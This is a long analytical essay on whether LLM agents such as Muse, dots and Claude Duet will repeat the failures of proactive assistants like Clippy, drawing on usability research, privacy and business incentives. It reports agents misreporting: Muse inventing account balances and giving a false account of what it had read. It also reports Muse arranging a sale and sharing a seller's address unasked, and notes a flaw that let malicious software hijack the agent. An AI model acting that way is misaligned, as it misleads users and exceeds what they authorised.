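In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman objected that human-like figures mislead designers, who put effort into the figure and neglect the interface, and deceive users about what the software can do. As Shneiderman and Maes record, he was most concerned about responsibility. He could produce numerous press articles that blamed a computer for a failure that a programmer or an operator had caused. A character with a face gives people something else to blame by mistake.

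Nass's revised paper clip is an odd example of this. It blamed Microsoft but presented itself as the user's innocent friend, although in a real product Microsoft would have been responsible for the clip too.

Maes replied that people were wrong to assume agents need to be personified. Most agents had no character, and most did not even use natural language. When Shneiderman quoted her earlier prediction that agents would appear as "living entities on the screen" with facial expressions, she said the quotation came from separate work on synthetic characters in virtual environments.

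Her reply is a good answer to the charge that agents need faces, but a member of the audience raised a harder problem. He said research at Stanford had shown that once a computer talks, people can't be prevented from treating it as a person. Shneiderman and Maes both doubted that speech would be very useful outside special situations, such as driving. Neither explained what a designer should do if talking to computers became normal.

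Conversation with software has become normal, in text as well as speech. Maes could avoid prompting social responses by building agents that highlighted a film or reordered a list of links. The designer of an LLM agent can remove the face, but the agent will still hold a conversation. Reeves and Nass found that people were polite to a program that displayed prepared sentences and didn't adapt to what they told it, so a language model that answers what someone has just written should prompt at least as strong a social response.

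### Face, name, tone and behaviour

The Office Assistant combined all four, so it is hard to tell which one people disliked. Later experiments have varied the face while keeping most other things the same.

Kim, Chen and Zhang (2016), in *Anthropomorphized Helpers Undermine Autonomy and Enjoyment in Computer Games*, ran six experiments with three games. People enjoyed a game less, and were less motivated to keep playing, when the helper had human-like features than when it seemed to be a mindless tool. In the procedure Green describes in *Study Investigates Why We Hate Digital Assistants Like Clippy*, several hundred students played puzzle games and could click an icon when they got stuck. Some then saw a smiling face and others a faceless panel, but both groups got the same advice.

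Kim and colleagues concluded that the face reduced people's sense of autonomy. They measured this directly in one experiment, and in three others they tested whether the effect depended on how much people valued autonomy. The players had asked for help and got the same advice either way, so a face can do some harm even without interruptions or bad guesses.

It is less clear how much this matters outside games. People do puzzles because they want to solve them, so a helper that seems like another person may make the solution feel less like their own. That would matter much less with a chore.

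Another experiment found benefits from a character. Guo and Goh (2016), in *Evaluation of affective embodied agents in an information literacy game*, randomly assigned 159 students to play one of three versions of a game that taught them how to find and use information. One version had a character that expressed emotion, another had a neutral character, and the third had none. The emotional character increased students' motivation, enjoyment and intention to use the game, and made the game seem more useful to them. But it made no significant difference to how much they learned.

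The two results are compatible because an expressive companion in a lesson has a different role from a helper that gives away the answer to a puzzle. Guo and Goh's result is also a reason to be cautious about surveys, since students rated the game as more useful with the emotional character even though they had learned no more from it.

The evidence on names comes mostly from robots. In BBC Science Focus' *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant*, the researcher Kate Darling notes that more than 80% of Roomba robot vacuums have names. Some owners who send one in for repair refuse a new replacement because they want their own back. Darling and Daniella DiPaola also studied Marty, a 1.9-metre robot with googly eyes that patrolled supermarkets for spills. Shoppers called it "creepy" and complained that it followed them or got in their way. The largest surge of negative posts about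 Marty came when the store gave it a birthday party.

Marty had a friendly name too, so a name is not enough to make people fond of a machine. Owners choose the name of their own vacuum, while the supermarket chose Marty's and expected shoppers to accept it. But the owners had also bought a machine that cleaned their floors, whereas Marty mostly got in shoppers' way. The name may be more a result of affection than a cause of it. Swartz found that labels can still matter for an agent on a screen.

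Tone can influence what people believe as well as what they like. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment with medical questions, the phrase "I'm not sure" seems to have made people more careful, which is a reason not to ban all human-like language. Flattery, by contrast, may please people without informing them. Reeves and Nass predicted that people would like a computer that praised them, just as they like a person who does, even when the praise is undeserved.

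Atteberry told Vice that people hated the paper clip for how it acted, and that they would probably have hated any other character too. He has an interest in blaming the programmers, but he seems to be mostly right, since the other characters gave the same tips. The character did make some difference, because people made T-shirts about the paper clip but not about the yellow bar that advertised the same letter-writing feature. The comparison is imperfect, since the bar was also easier to ignore.

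Behaviour probably explains most of the hatred, while the character made it more personal. But good manners can't make people want a product they don't need. Bob's guides were tested against 200 social rules, and people still did not want them.

### Dots, Mico and plain text

Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes OpenAI's proactive assistants, called dots, as colourful, fuzzy characters that users can name. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. After the user picks one, the dot shows the order details and waits for approval before placing the order.

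The first such offer is quite polite by Nass's standard, because it is specific, easy to refuse and based on what the user is doing. A better test of the dot's manners is how it behaves after the user has refused dinner three nights in a row. Li and colleagues found that agents with a memory often failed to use earlier complaints when deciding how to behave. A dot that has stored its user's name, calendar and favourite restaurant but still repeats an unwanted offer might seem ruder than the paper clip did. People could excuse the paper clip as stupid, but they may suspect that the dot is ignoring them.

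Microsoft returned to animated characters in October 2025, when it announced Mico for its AI assistant, Copilot. Microsoft describes Mico as a warm, customisable character that reacts and changes colour during voice conversations. Mico is optional, and because it accompanies a conversation, it doesn't have to interrupt anyone's work. This avoids much of what people disliked about the Office Assistant. But if Kim and colleagues' result applies, some people will feel less in charge when Mico is on the screen, even if they started the conversation themselves.

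Microsoft also promised that Copilot would be "empathetic and supportive, not sycophantic" and would sometimes push back. This is a sensible aim if people enjoy undeserved praise, but it will be hard to check by asking users how much they like the assistant, because they may well prefer a flattering version.

Designers of a text-only agent with no character still have to choose its tone, including whether it thanks people, apologises or calls itself "I". Each of these choices may affect how readily people believe the agent. A company could measure this by giving groups of users the same agent with different faces and tones, planting the same errors in its work, and counting how many each group caught. Asking users which version they trusted most would be much less informative, since focus groups once chose the paper clip as the most trusted character.

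It's hard to predict whether a friendly character would make people more forgiving of errors. The politeness experiment suggests they might complain less, at least to the agent. But a character can also make a harmless fault seem personal. Reeves and Nass describe a project in which a bug made a character vanish from the screen, and users were upset because they thought it had left in anger. They recommended that a character always say goodbye before leaving. If a dot goes quiet because its sign-in to a website has expired, a plain message saying so would be more polite than a sad face.

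## Watching the user in order to help

The dot that suggested dinner could do so only because it had detected that its user was working late and had checked the calendar. Unlike a search engine, a proactive assistant has no typed question to show what the user wants, so it gets most of its evidence by watching the user.

In the calendar example, users wanted the service so rarely that the assistant should never have offered it without evidence that they wanted it, and it would have needed far stronger evidence to do anything destructive without asking. The text of a person's email can be strong evidence, while a pause in typing is weak. An assistant that takes on rarer or more serious jobs therefore has a reason to look at more of a person's life.

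A proactive assistant has to look at far more than it uses. If it checks the screen every few seconds, it will mostly see moments when the user doesn't want help. Users can reduce the need for this monitoring by giving instructions. If someone asks to be told when a particular television gets cheaper, the agent can watch the price without reading their email to guess that they might care.

### What each generation observed

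| Assistant | What it observed | Where the data went |
|---|---|---|
| Office Assistant (1997) | A few recent actions in one program, and questions typed to it | Stayed on the user's computer, with no lasting profile |
| MIT agents (1990s) | Web pages, email and files | Mostly stayed on the user's computer, though Firefly kept a central record of people's tastes |
| Google Now (2012) | Location, searches and email | Google's servers |
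| Recall (2024) | Pictures of nearly everything on the screen | Stayed on the user's computer |
| Muse (2026) | Conversations, and whatever the user's apps, accounts and permissions let it reach | A virtual machine in Meta's cloud |

People worried about this monitoring from the beginning. In its 1997 article on the Office Assistant, Salon warned, "The Assistant is watching you," and called the monitoring a step in a "decidedly Orwellian direction."

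In fact the Assistant monitored very little. Horvitz told the magazine that it used keywords to guess what people were asking about, and that its periodic tips were essentially random. Office had no routine way to send Microsoft data on what people did. Microsoft began collecting such data with Office 2003, from customers who consented. Salon was reacting mostly to Microsoft's advertising, which promised an assistant that anticipated people's needs, and to plans for later versions that would track every keystroke and time how long a user lingered over a menu. Lumiere had already done some of this in the laboratory.

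### Three separate objections

Some people dislike feeling watched, whatever happens to the data. An assistant can cause this feeling without having observed anything. The Reuters investigation *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes a Meta employee who used Muse for weather and tide reports for fishing. One day Muse added his supposed balances at two financial companies, to the cent. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared it had sent him somebody else's information.

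*This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that a member of Meta's AI team told colleagues Muse seemed to be making such things up. He blamed built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions, and said the inventions tended to involve uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. If Muse invented them, Meta's attempt to make it more proactive had frightened a user about data Muse didn't have.

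Another objection is that the company might train models on the information, use it to sell advertising, or keep it for purposes it hasn't decided on yet. EPIC, an American privacy group, points out in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" may suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest, which the software doesn't have. A human travel agent who read a client's letters would be easier to hold to account.

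The data may also reach other people through a breach, malicious software or a tricked agent. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) quotes Patrick Wardle, a Mac security specialist, who warned that the access Muse needs could let attackers "invisibly hijack" a user's digital life. InternetUA's *Досьє на кожного* (2026) reports that Meta later fixed a flaw in the Mac version that let malicious software take over the assistant and use its permissions. Older assistants were much less attractive to attackers, who would have gained very little by controlling the paper clip.

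An agent can expose its user without any attacker. In September 2026 a man selling something on Facebook Marketplace found that Muse had agreed a price, given the buyer his home address and arranged a pickup without his realising that anyone was coming. Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. A ban on sharing the address wouldn't work, because somebody selling a bulky item eventually has to give one out. The agent has to share it only at the right time and with the right person.

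### Microsoft's Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for a new line of Windows computers. It took a picture of the screen every few seconds and let users search for anything they had seen. Unlike the Office Assistant, which had annoyed people while observing very little, Recall didn't interrupt anyone or offer unrequested advice, so it is useful evidence of how people react to observation by itself.

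The pictures stayed on the user's computer, and Microsoft said it would not train its models on them. This largely answered the objection about the company's use of data, but other people could still steal it. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that Recall stored the text from the pictures in an ordinary database, which malicious software on the same computer could copy. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released TotalRecall, a program that did this. An intruder would no longer have to search a computer for its owner's secrets, because Recall had already collected and indexed them. Britain's data protection regulator asked Microsoft what safeguards it had.

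On 7 June Microsoft said Recall would be off unless users turned it on, and that they would have to confirm their identity before opening it. Six days later it pulled Recall from the computers' 18 June launch. In September it described a redesign that encrypted the pictures, processed them in a protected part of the computer, and tried to filter out passwords and card numbers. Users could also remove Recall completely. The general release began on 25 April 2025, about ten months late.

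The redesign gave the computer's owner much better protection. It did less for the people the owner talks to, who hadn't agreed to be recorded. If someone sends a disappearing message to a friend who uses Recall, a screenshot of it may remain after the message is gone. In May 2025 the encrypted messaging service Signal changed its Windows program to block screenshots by default, using a feature intended to stop people copying films.

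### What Muse reads

Meta clearly expected trouble over privacy. In *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, Albergotti (2026) counted the word "secure" 11 times in the announcement. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that each agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, and that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. A separate program, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta says it doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems, but Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* reports that Meta trains its models on those conversations unless users opt out.

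In late September Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., wrote that Muse had read private conversations in the Messages app on his Mac without permission. Meta's Andy Stone replied that this was impossible unless the user had switched on both Full Disk Access and a connector for Messages (Сизов, 2026, *Журналіст припустив, що Muse читає особисті повідомлення користувача без дозволу*).

In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026), a Mac developer, tested part of this by trying to open the Messages database from his own program, but the Mac blocked the attempt. When he tried again through another program that did have access, a warning appeared that he thought Aten would have noticed. He was fairly confident that Muse did not read the database without permission, but he couldn't say what had happened on Aten's computer. He concluded that Muse's own explanation to Aten, that it had read his notifications,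 was made up. Users therefore can't find out what an agent has read just by asking it.

Reuters later found ways around the connectors. Together with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, it asked Muse to read Signal messages on several kinds of device. Muse got them from notifications on an Android phone. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and the accessibility settings that help people with disabilities operate a computer. Paul says Muse was using permissions from its initial setup in ways a user might not expect. The tests don't establish what happened to Aten, since they involved a different app and the testers had asked for the messages. But they show that Reece's test was too narrow to settle the question, because a program that can't open the file where messages are stored may still be able to read them off the screen.

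Meta called the examples Reuters had found "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. In a fuller reply reported by Ma, Meta said that Android users have to opt in to notification access and Mac users have to confirm screen access twice. But one Meta employee had told colleagues that notification access was on by default. Even if users do have to opt in, they may not realise that giving an app access to notifications lets it read their encrypted messages. Apple changed its operating system in November to give people more control over the data agents use.

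Muse also collects information about people who have never used it. Time's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports internal instructions for mapping users' contacts and for sharing anonymised insights across Meta's system. InternetUA, relaying a report by WIRED, describes an hourly process that updates "a page for every person in the user's life", with birthdays, past conflicts, an estimate of how close the person is to the user, and gift ideas. Meta replied that the information comes only from public sources and from what users choose to share, that it stays in the user's own virtual machine, and that users can erase it. This is a reasonable reply to the user, but it gives no control to a friend whose divorce is recorded on one of these pages.

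The table shows how four designs deal with the three objections:

| Design | Feeling of being watched | Use by the company | Exposure to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep data on the user's computer, as Recall does | Remains | Largely answered | Malicious software on that computer may still reach it |
| Encrypt cloud data with a key only the user holds, as Meta plans for Muse | Remains | Largely answered | Protects against a breach, but a tricked agent could still reveal the data |
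| Avoid mentioning what the software has seen | Reduced | Remains | Remains |
| Ask before reading each new app or account | Reduced | Less data to use | Less data to lose |

Asking the user's permission to watch each source helps most, but it adds to the approval requests that people already stop reading. Every refusal also leaves the assistant with less evidence for its guesses.

### When a correct suggestion feels intrusive

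Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal. The reminder may well have been useful, but she called it "an extreme privacy violation" because she didn't remember giving Muse access to other apps.

Research on advertising helps explain her reaction, since advertisers also guess what people want from what they have done. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Tami Kim, Kate Barasz and Leslie John (2019) told people why they were seeing an advertisement. People were less interested in the product if the explanation revealed that the company had tracked them on other websites or inferred something they hadn't stated. Explanations based on what they had done on the same website, or had told the company, did not have this effect. The employee's reminder was similar to the unwelcome kind because it used information from an app that she thought was separate.

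How an assistant presents a suggestion matters too. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker (2011), in *Online Display Advertising*, analysed a large field experiment and found that advertisements worked better if they matched the content of the web page or were hard to ignore, but advertisements with both features worked worse than those with only one. The effect was strongest among people who had refused to state their income, which suggests that privacy was part of the reason. A proactive assistant that interrupts with a highly relevant suggestion combines the same two features.

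A company could make people feel less watched by giving them better privacy controls, even if it went on using their data as before. Tucker (2014), in *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls*, studied an advertising experiment on a social network that improved its privacy controls partway through. Afterwards, users were nearly twice as likely to click on advertisements that mentioned their personal information, although advertisers were using the same data.

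People may react less strongly to an assistant than to the ads in these studies. Advertisers want to sell something, whereas people install an assistant for help and may expect it to know things about them. A direct test would give people the same correct suggestion from an assistant and vary only the stated source of the information.

### Did privacy make any assistant fail?

There is little evidence that privacy concerns made assistants fail in the 1990s. The users Salon quoted complained about the characters' looks and manners, while the reporter brought up surveillance. Swartz's interviews and Microsoft's own explanations also point to other causes. Privacy doesn't seem to have ended Google Now either. It had far more information about people than the paper clip did, and Google gradually absorbed it into its other products.

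The clearest privacy failure was Facebook's Beacon, which wasn't an assistant but did act unasked. From November 2007, it told users' friends what those users had bought on other websites. One man's wife learned from Facebook that he had bought her a ring. Zuckerberg apologised within a month and let users turn Beacon off, and the company closed it in 2009 as part of a legal settlement. In July 2026, Meta removed an image generator called Muse Image from Instagram three days after launching it. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* explains that people could use it to alter photographs from strangers' public accounts unless the owners found a setting to prevent this. In both cases, people could see at once that the product had exposed them to somebody else.

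Recall is good evidence that privacy and security objections can delay a product and force its maker to redesign it. It is weaker evidence about what users will tolerate, because most of the criticism came from experts before the public could try Recall. Muse had passed 10 million downloads by November despite the complaints. But download figures can't show how many people didn't install it because they didn't trust Meta. Unlike Office users who switched off the paper clip, those people never had the product.

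## Whether the old failures are evidence about LLM agents

Some of the people who stayed away from Muse may have been thinking of the paper clip as much as their privacy. Predicting that the new assistants will fail because the old ones did takes three premises:

1. The old assistants failed because they were proactive.
2. The causes of their failure did not depend on the weak technology of the time.
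3. LLM agents work under the same conditions.

If all three are true, people will probably reject LLM agents too. If any is false, the agents might still fail for some new reason, but the history would be weak evidence that they will.

### Did the assistants fail because they were proactive?

A feature can last even if it offers help that users didn't request. In 1995, Word began underlining misspelled words as people typed, and almost every writing program now does the same. Search engines complete queries before users finish typing them. Word even makes changes unasked, such as correcting "teh" to "the", and phones correct far more. Most people leave autocorrect on, though they joke about it as they joked about the paper clip.

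Firefly's successors have done well too. Microsoft bought the company in 1998, and online shops and film services adopted similar recommendation methods. In *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt of Netflix estimated that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people watched. Netflix's home screen consists almost entirely of recommendations, so that figure overstates how much people welcome them, but people have not rejected them.

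The Remembrance Agent, from Maes's group, is a less certain success. Bradley Rhodes designed it to show a few lines at the bottom of a text editor, listing old emails and notes related to whatever the user was writing. He used it himself for years, but few people outside the laboratory ever did. It shows that a proactive assistant can be pleasant to use for years, but not that the public would want one.

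Inline code completion is the closest of these to an LLM agent, because a language model writes the suggestions. GitHub Copilot, on general sale since 2022, shows each suggestion as grey text ahead of the cursor. Pressing Tab accepts it, and typing anything else dismisses it. GitHub reported in 2023 that programmers accepted nearly 30% of the suggestions. Many of them paid $10 a month for Copilot even though they rejected most of what it suggested.

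The premise is therefore false as it stands. None of these features has a cartoon character, but the character can't be the only reason people dislike some proactive features, because they also disliked Microsoft's adaptive menus in Office 2000, which had no character. These menus opened with a short list of basic commands and the ones the user had chosen recently, and hid the rest until the user clicked an arrow or waited a few seconds. Microsoft wanted to make Office look simpler, but people went looking for a command and found that it had gone, or that its neighbours had moved. Jensen Harris, who worked on the redesign that replaced these menus in 2007, concluded that automatic customisation does more harm than good unless it is close to perfect.

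Experiments support the same conclusion. *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Leah Findlater and Joanna McGrenere, 2004) found that people were slower with a menu that rearranged itself than with one that stayed put. *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Krzysztof Gajos and colleagues, 2006) tested a design that copied the commands a person was likely to need onto a separate toolbar and left the originals alone. Participants preferred it to a version that moved the commands. Both designs made predictions, but a wrong prediction did much less harm when every command was still in its usual place.

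### What the surviving features have in common

Three properties distinguish fairly well between the features people kept and the ones they rejected. The kept features are easy to ignore and easy to undo, and they appear where the user is already looking, without covering or moving anything.

| Feature | Easy to ignore? | Cheap to undo? | In place? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling underlines | Yes | Nothing to undo | Yes | Kept |
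| Autocorrect | Usually | Yes, if noticed | Yes | Kept, with complaints |
| Recommendations | Yes | Nothing to undo | Yes | Kept |
| Inline code completion | Yes | Nothing changes until the user accepts | Yes | Kept |
| Adaptive menus | No, because the command was missing | Only by finding the setting | No, because commands moved | Dropped |
| The letter tip | No | It could come back | No, it appeared beside the text and broke into the writing | Dropped |

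All three properties reduce the harm of a wrong guess. In Horvitz's formula for the break-even probability, p\* = L / (L + B), L is this harm and B is the benefit of a right guess. Suppose an adaptive menu saves half a second when it shows the right command and wastes four seconds when it doesn't. It has to be right 89% of the time to break even. Suppose instead that a wrong code suggestion takes a one-second glance and a right one saves five seconds of typing. It breaks even at 17%, so an acceptance rate of 30% is enough.

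These timings are invented, and reading suggested code often takes longer. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues found that the programmers they observed spent about a fifth of their time checking Copilot's suggestions. Still, the arithmetic shows how people can be happy with a feature that is usually wrong, yet find another annoying even though it is right most of the time.

A pattern in six features is easy to find after learning which ones survived. The kept features are also all small, so perhaps people tolerate unrequested help with one word or one film but would dislike it at any larger scale, however politely it was offered. But the results of McFarlane's experiment, which deliberately varied how interruptions were presented, also favoured those that people could leave until they were ready.

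A more accurate first premise would be that the old assistants failed partly because their unrequested help was hard to ignore or undo. This premise is much better supported, and it allows that people would keep some proactive assistants.

### Would better technology have saved them?

Some failures provide almost no evidence about whether people want unrequested help. If the technology of a period is too poor for any assistant to work, even a well-designed one will fail. M.G. Siegler, an investor and blogger, takes this view of the whole history in *Profoundly Proactive* (2026). He grants that a great many AI assistants have failed, but thinks this time is different because language models can do the tasks.

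The assistants of the 2010s are a good test because their makers had more data and computing power than Microsoft had in 1997 but still lacked capable language models. Companies cut back four of them, for quite different reasons.

Of the failed assistants, Facebook's M most obviously depended on technology that didn't exist yet. In August 2015, Facebook began offering it in Messenger to a small group of people in California, who could ask for nearly anything, such as booking a restaurant or arguing with a phone company. Human contractors did whatever the software couldn't, and the software was supposed to learn from them and gradually replace them. When Facebook closed the service in January 2018, Wired reported, citing a source familiar with the project, that M had never automated more than about 30% of its work. People liked having an assistant that could do anything, but their requests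 were too varied for the software to learn, and the labour was too expensive to offer to everyone.

Facebook's M mostly waited for requests, so its closure isn't evidence against proactive software. In 2017 Facebook also added a proactive feature, M Suggestions, to Messenger. If somebody mentioned owing money in a conversation, for example, it offered to send a payment. Facebook kept the suggestions when it closed the full service.

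Google Now, the most proactive of the four, seems to have been hurt by a reorganisation rather than by users rejecting it. Recode reported in 2015 that most of the original team had left after Google's leadership changed and the project was brought more closely under the search business. Google later turned the stream of cards into a feed of mostly news. The useful cards became features of other Google products. Its calendar and email programs pick out flights and bookings, and its maps warn of traffic on the way to work. As with Maes's agents, people stopped thinking of these features as an assistant once they worked.

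Cortana lost its best platform when Microsoft's phones failed, because an assistant on a desktop computer has fewer opportunities to be useful than one on a phone. Its ambitious proactive features included one, added in 2017, that searched a person's email for promises, such as sending a report by Friday, and offered reminders, much like Claude Duet does now. Microsoft withdrew the phone apps in 2021 and the Windows app in 2023. That year Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the Financial Times that Cortana and its rivals had all been "dumb as a rock". Nadella was promoting Microsoft's new language-model products, so he had an incentive to blame the old technology.

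Alexa is the best evidence that people objected to unrequested help in that decade. After answering a question, it often added a suggestion that began "by the way". Users complained for years about these suggestions and about having no lasting way to switch them off. A spoken suggestion is hard to ignore because the listener has to hear it out or interrupt.

The guesses were sometimes terrible too. In 2020, Amazon announced a system for predicting what a customer might want next. In its example, someone asks how long to steep tea and the system offers to set a timer. Amazon admitted that an early prototype had responded to a request for chicken recipes by offering to play chicken sounds. A modern language model would be very unlikely to make that mistake, but it could still interrupt someone who only wanted to know about tea.

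Amazon cut the Alexa teams in 2022 mostly for financial reasons. It had sold the speakers cheaply, expecting to earn money when people shopped through them, but customers used them for music, timers and lights. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

Siegler draws a lesson from Alexa and Siri that is nearly the opposite of the first premise. He thinks people who can ask for anything often can't think of anything to ask, so they try one idea and stop. An assistant that makes suggestions gives them a reason to continue. Internal documents that Bloomberg obtained in 2021 partly support him. Amazon had found that new Alexa users discovered half of the features they would ever use within about three hours. But Amazon tried to solve this problem with "by the way", and it made people angry. Siegler also warns that an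 assistant that is too proactive will push people to turn it off.

The assistants of the 2010s therefore give the second premise little support. Weak technology explains much of what happened to M and some of what happened to Cortana and Alexa, and business decisions explain much of the rest. Only "by the way" clearly repeats the pattern of the Office Assistant.

A newer case is more informative because weak technology cannot explain the failure. TecStudio's *Claude Duet conecta apps de trabalho, mas às vezes erra o tom* (2026) summarises a test in which a reporter for The Verge connected Claude Duet to his work email, calendar, documents and Slack, a workplace messaging service, for a week. Duet could match a meeting summary to a private message about the same subject, and it worked out who his boss was from a shared document. No assistant of the 1990s could have done anything like this.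 But Duet also kept offering to help him start his drafts, although he writes for a living and preferred to start them himself.

Duet repeated the letter tip's mistake almost thirty years later. It correctly detected that the reporter had something to write but wrongly inferred that he wanted help with it. A model that is better at inferring what someone is doing isn't necessarily better at inferring what they would like to do themselves. One reviewer's experience can't show how common the mistake is, but it shows that a very capable model can still make it.

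So the second premise is true of only some causes. Language models have largely fixed absurd guesses and the inability to understand requests, but they haven't removed the temptation to offer help to people who don't need it.

### Do LLM agents face the same conditions?

The clearest difference is that the new assistants guess better. But the experiments on timing showed that they are much better at understanding a message than at judging whether to offer help.

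People can also correct an agent in ordinary language, which Office users could not do with the paper clip. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Stephen Radochia (2026), who collects old electronics, describes asking Muse to search eBay twice a day for bargains. The first list, he writes, was poor, with items in bad condition or of the wrong kind. He explained that he wanted only things that were new in the box or in excellent condition, newest first, with a fixed price. After that, the list was what he wanted, and it saved him about half an hour each evening.

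But Radochia was refining a job that he had requested. An instruction to stop making a certain kind of suggestion is harder for an agent to follow, because the instruction must still apply months later, in situations that may look quite different. Li and colleagues found that agents often stored such complaints and then failed to use them. Being able to correct an agent in plain words is a big advantage for delegated tasks, but so far a less certain one for unrequested help.

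The makers also seem to have learned to present suggestions in ways that are easy to dismiss or ignore. Duet puts its suggestions on cards that the user can swipe one way to dismiss and the other way to start. *Meta's Amusing Muse* (Siegler, 2026) describes a separate Ideas tab, where Muse lists things the user might ask for and updates them based on the user's conversations and connected accounts. People can ignore a tab they open by choice about as easily as a list of recommended films. Phone notifications are harder to ignore, and all three products send messages of some kind.

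Most users of the new products chose them, whereas the Office Assistant came with Office. People had to join a waiting list for Duet, and dots were at first available only on ChatGPT's Pro plan, which started at $100 a month according to *How I'm Using AI Agents* (Caplan, 2026). Muse is free for ordinary use, with paid plans at $20 and $100. People who pay $100 a month for an agent probably want unrequested help far more often than the average Office user did. They are therefore less likely to reject it, but their satisfaction is a poor guide to how everyone else will react.

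That difference is already shrinking. On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan at no extra charge, and to Plus and Pro users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. It also gave dots a place in the bottom bar of the ChatGPT phone app. Companies can try them free until 13 January. Ortiz reports that OpenAI will then turn them on by default for enterprise teams. An office worker who finds a dot in the company's software in January will be in much the same position as one who found a paper clip in Word in 1997. If people reject LLM agents for the old reasons, enterprise teams will probably be the first to do so.

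Agents can also do much more than the old assistants could, so the comparison with the past understates their risk. According to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Zuckerberg told analysts in October that shopping was the most common use of Muse and that the average purchase was over $200. People bought so much in the first week that Meta had to ask its payment company to raise credit limits. A wrong offer to lay out a letter wasted a few seconds, but a mistaken purchase means a return, a refund claim or a loss, even with approval requests. For some actions, L in Horvitz's formula is now far larger than it was for any of the features that people kept.

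### Who gains from a suggestion

Microsoft gained very little each time the paper clip appeared. The Office team wanted customers to notice a new feature, but the customers had already paid for the software. Meta will have a more direct financial interest in making Muse suggest products such as Halloween costumes, because it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Zuckerberg expects the agent to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, which bring in several hundred dollars a year from each American.

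The worked example from the calendar assistant shows how such an interest can change an agent's behaviour. There, asking was better than silence if the user wanted the service with a probability above 0.29. Suppose the company counts its own fee as a benefit, and this adds 0.2 to the value of asking when the user accepts. The threshold falls to 0.22. The user would then get more questions and a larger share of unwanted ones, and the formula would appear to justify every one of them. (The size of the fee's effect is invented, and Meta hasn't said that it will calculate anything in this way.)

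Osmonbekov also points out that people who leave their shopping to Muse give Meta more influence over which sellers they discover. A suggestion can therefore be welcome and well timed but still point to the wrong shop. Users of the Office Assistant had no reason to suspect that anyone had paid for its tip about writing letters.

Makers benefit differently from frequent use. Duet's background checks use up the subscriber's allowance, so Anthropic has a reason to limit them. Voorhees (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Dots* that dots' work at launch didn't count against the user's subscription, so OpenAI paid for each extra check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that computing costs were one reason for the limited release. But a subscription company also wants people to feel that their agent does something for them every week, and unrequested messages are an easy way to remind them.

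Amazon's position with Alexa was similar to Meta's, but shopping revenue never covered Alexa's costs because people didn't want to shop by voice. Muse's early sales suggest that people are more willing to shop through an agent that can show them what it has found. This removes one cause of Alexa's decline but strengthens the motive for unsolicited suggestions like Alexa's "by the way" prompts.

The third premise is therefore partly false. The new products should benefit from better guesses, correction in plain language and willing users, but their wider powers and their makers' interest in sales should hurt them.

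### Adoption and continued use

Muse has spread quickly. *Meta's Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Muse was the twelfth app ever to reach that many downloads so fast, according to estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower. Zuckerberg said that the number of people who had set up an agent was more than twice the number Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, had reached at the same stage.

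Meta bought some of this attention. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites Sensor Tower's estimate that Muse took up 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October, up from 23% in September. Meta also promoted it in Instagram and WhatsApp. According to ClawBeat's *Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me* (2026), a summary of a critical WIRED review, Muse had over 900,000 downloads in its first week, or about 130,000 a day. To reach 10.2 million by the fortieth day, it must have averaged roughly 280,000 a day after that. Word of mouth from satisfied users could explain the increase, but so could the advertising.

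Downloads measure curiosity about a product, but the comparison with the Office Assistant depends on whether people keep using it once they know what it is like.

The best published figure is Sensor Tower's estimate that 30% of American users were still using Muse seven days after installing it. This is high for a phone app, since most lose the great majority of new users within a week. The other 70% or so had stopped using Muse, or at least weren't active on the seventh day. Alexa lost a smaller share of its new users, with 15% to 25% giving up by their second week in some years, according to Bloomberg's documents. But people who have bought a speaker have more reason to persist than people who have installed a free app.

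Meta's own figure is ambiguous. Osmonbekov writes that a quarter of the people who adopted Muse use it daily, while Shao writes that about a quarter use it on any given day. The figure could mean that 2.5 million people use Muse every day and the other 7.5 million have stopped, or that all 10 million open it about once every four days. At October's download rate, roughly a tenth of a typical day's users could also have been trying it for the first time.

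Even accurate usage figures would combine errands with welcome suggestions. They may also include responses to unwanted suggestions, since a person who opens the app to dismiss a notification probably counts as active. Comparing Muse with the Office Assistant would require Meta to publish how many people keep the agent but turn off its suggestions.

OpenAI's wider release of dots in December is also weak evidence about users. OpenAI attributes the expansion to more efficient models, and the launch seems to have gone well enough that the company saw no reason to hold it back.

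### What the first reviewers found

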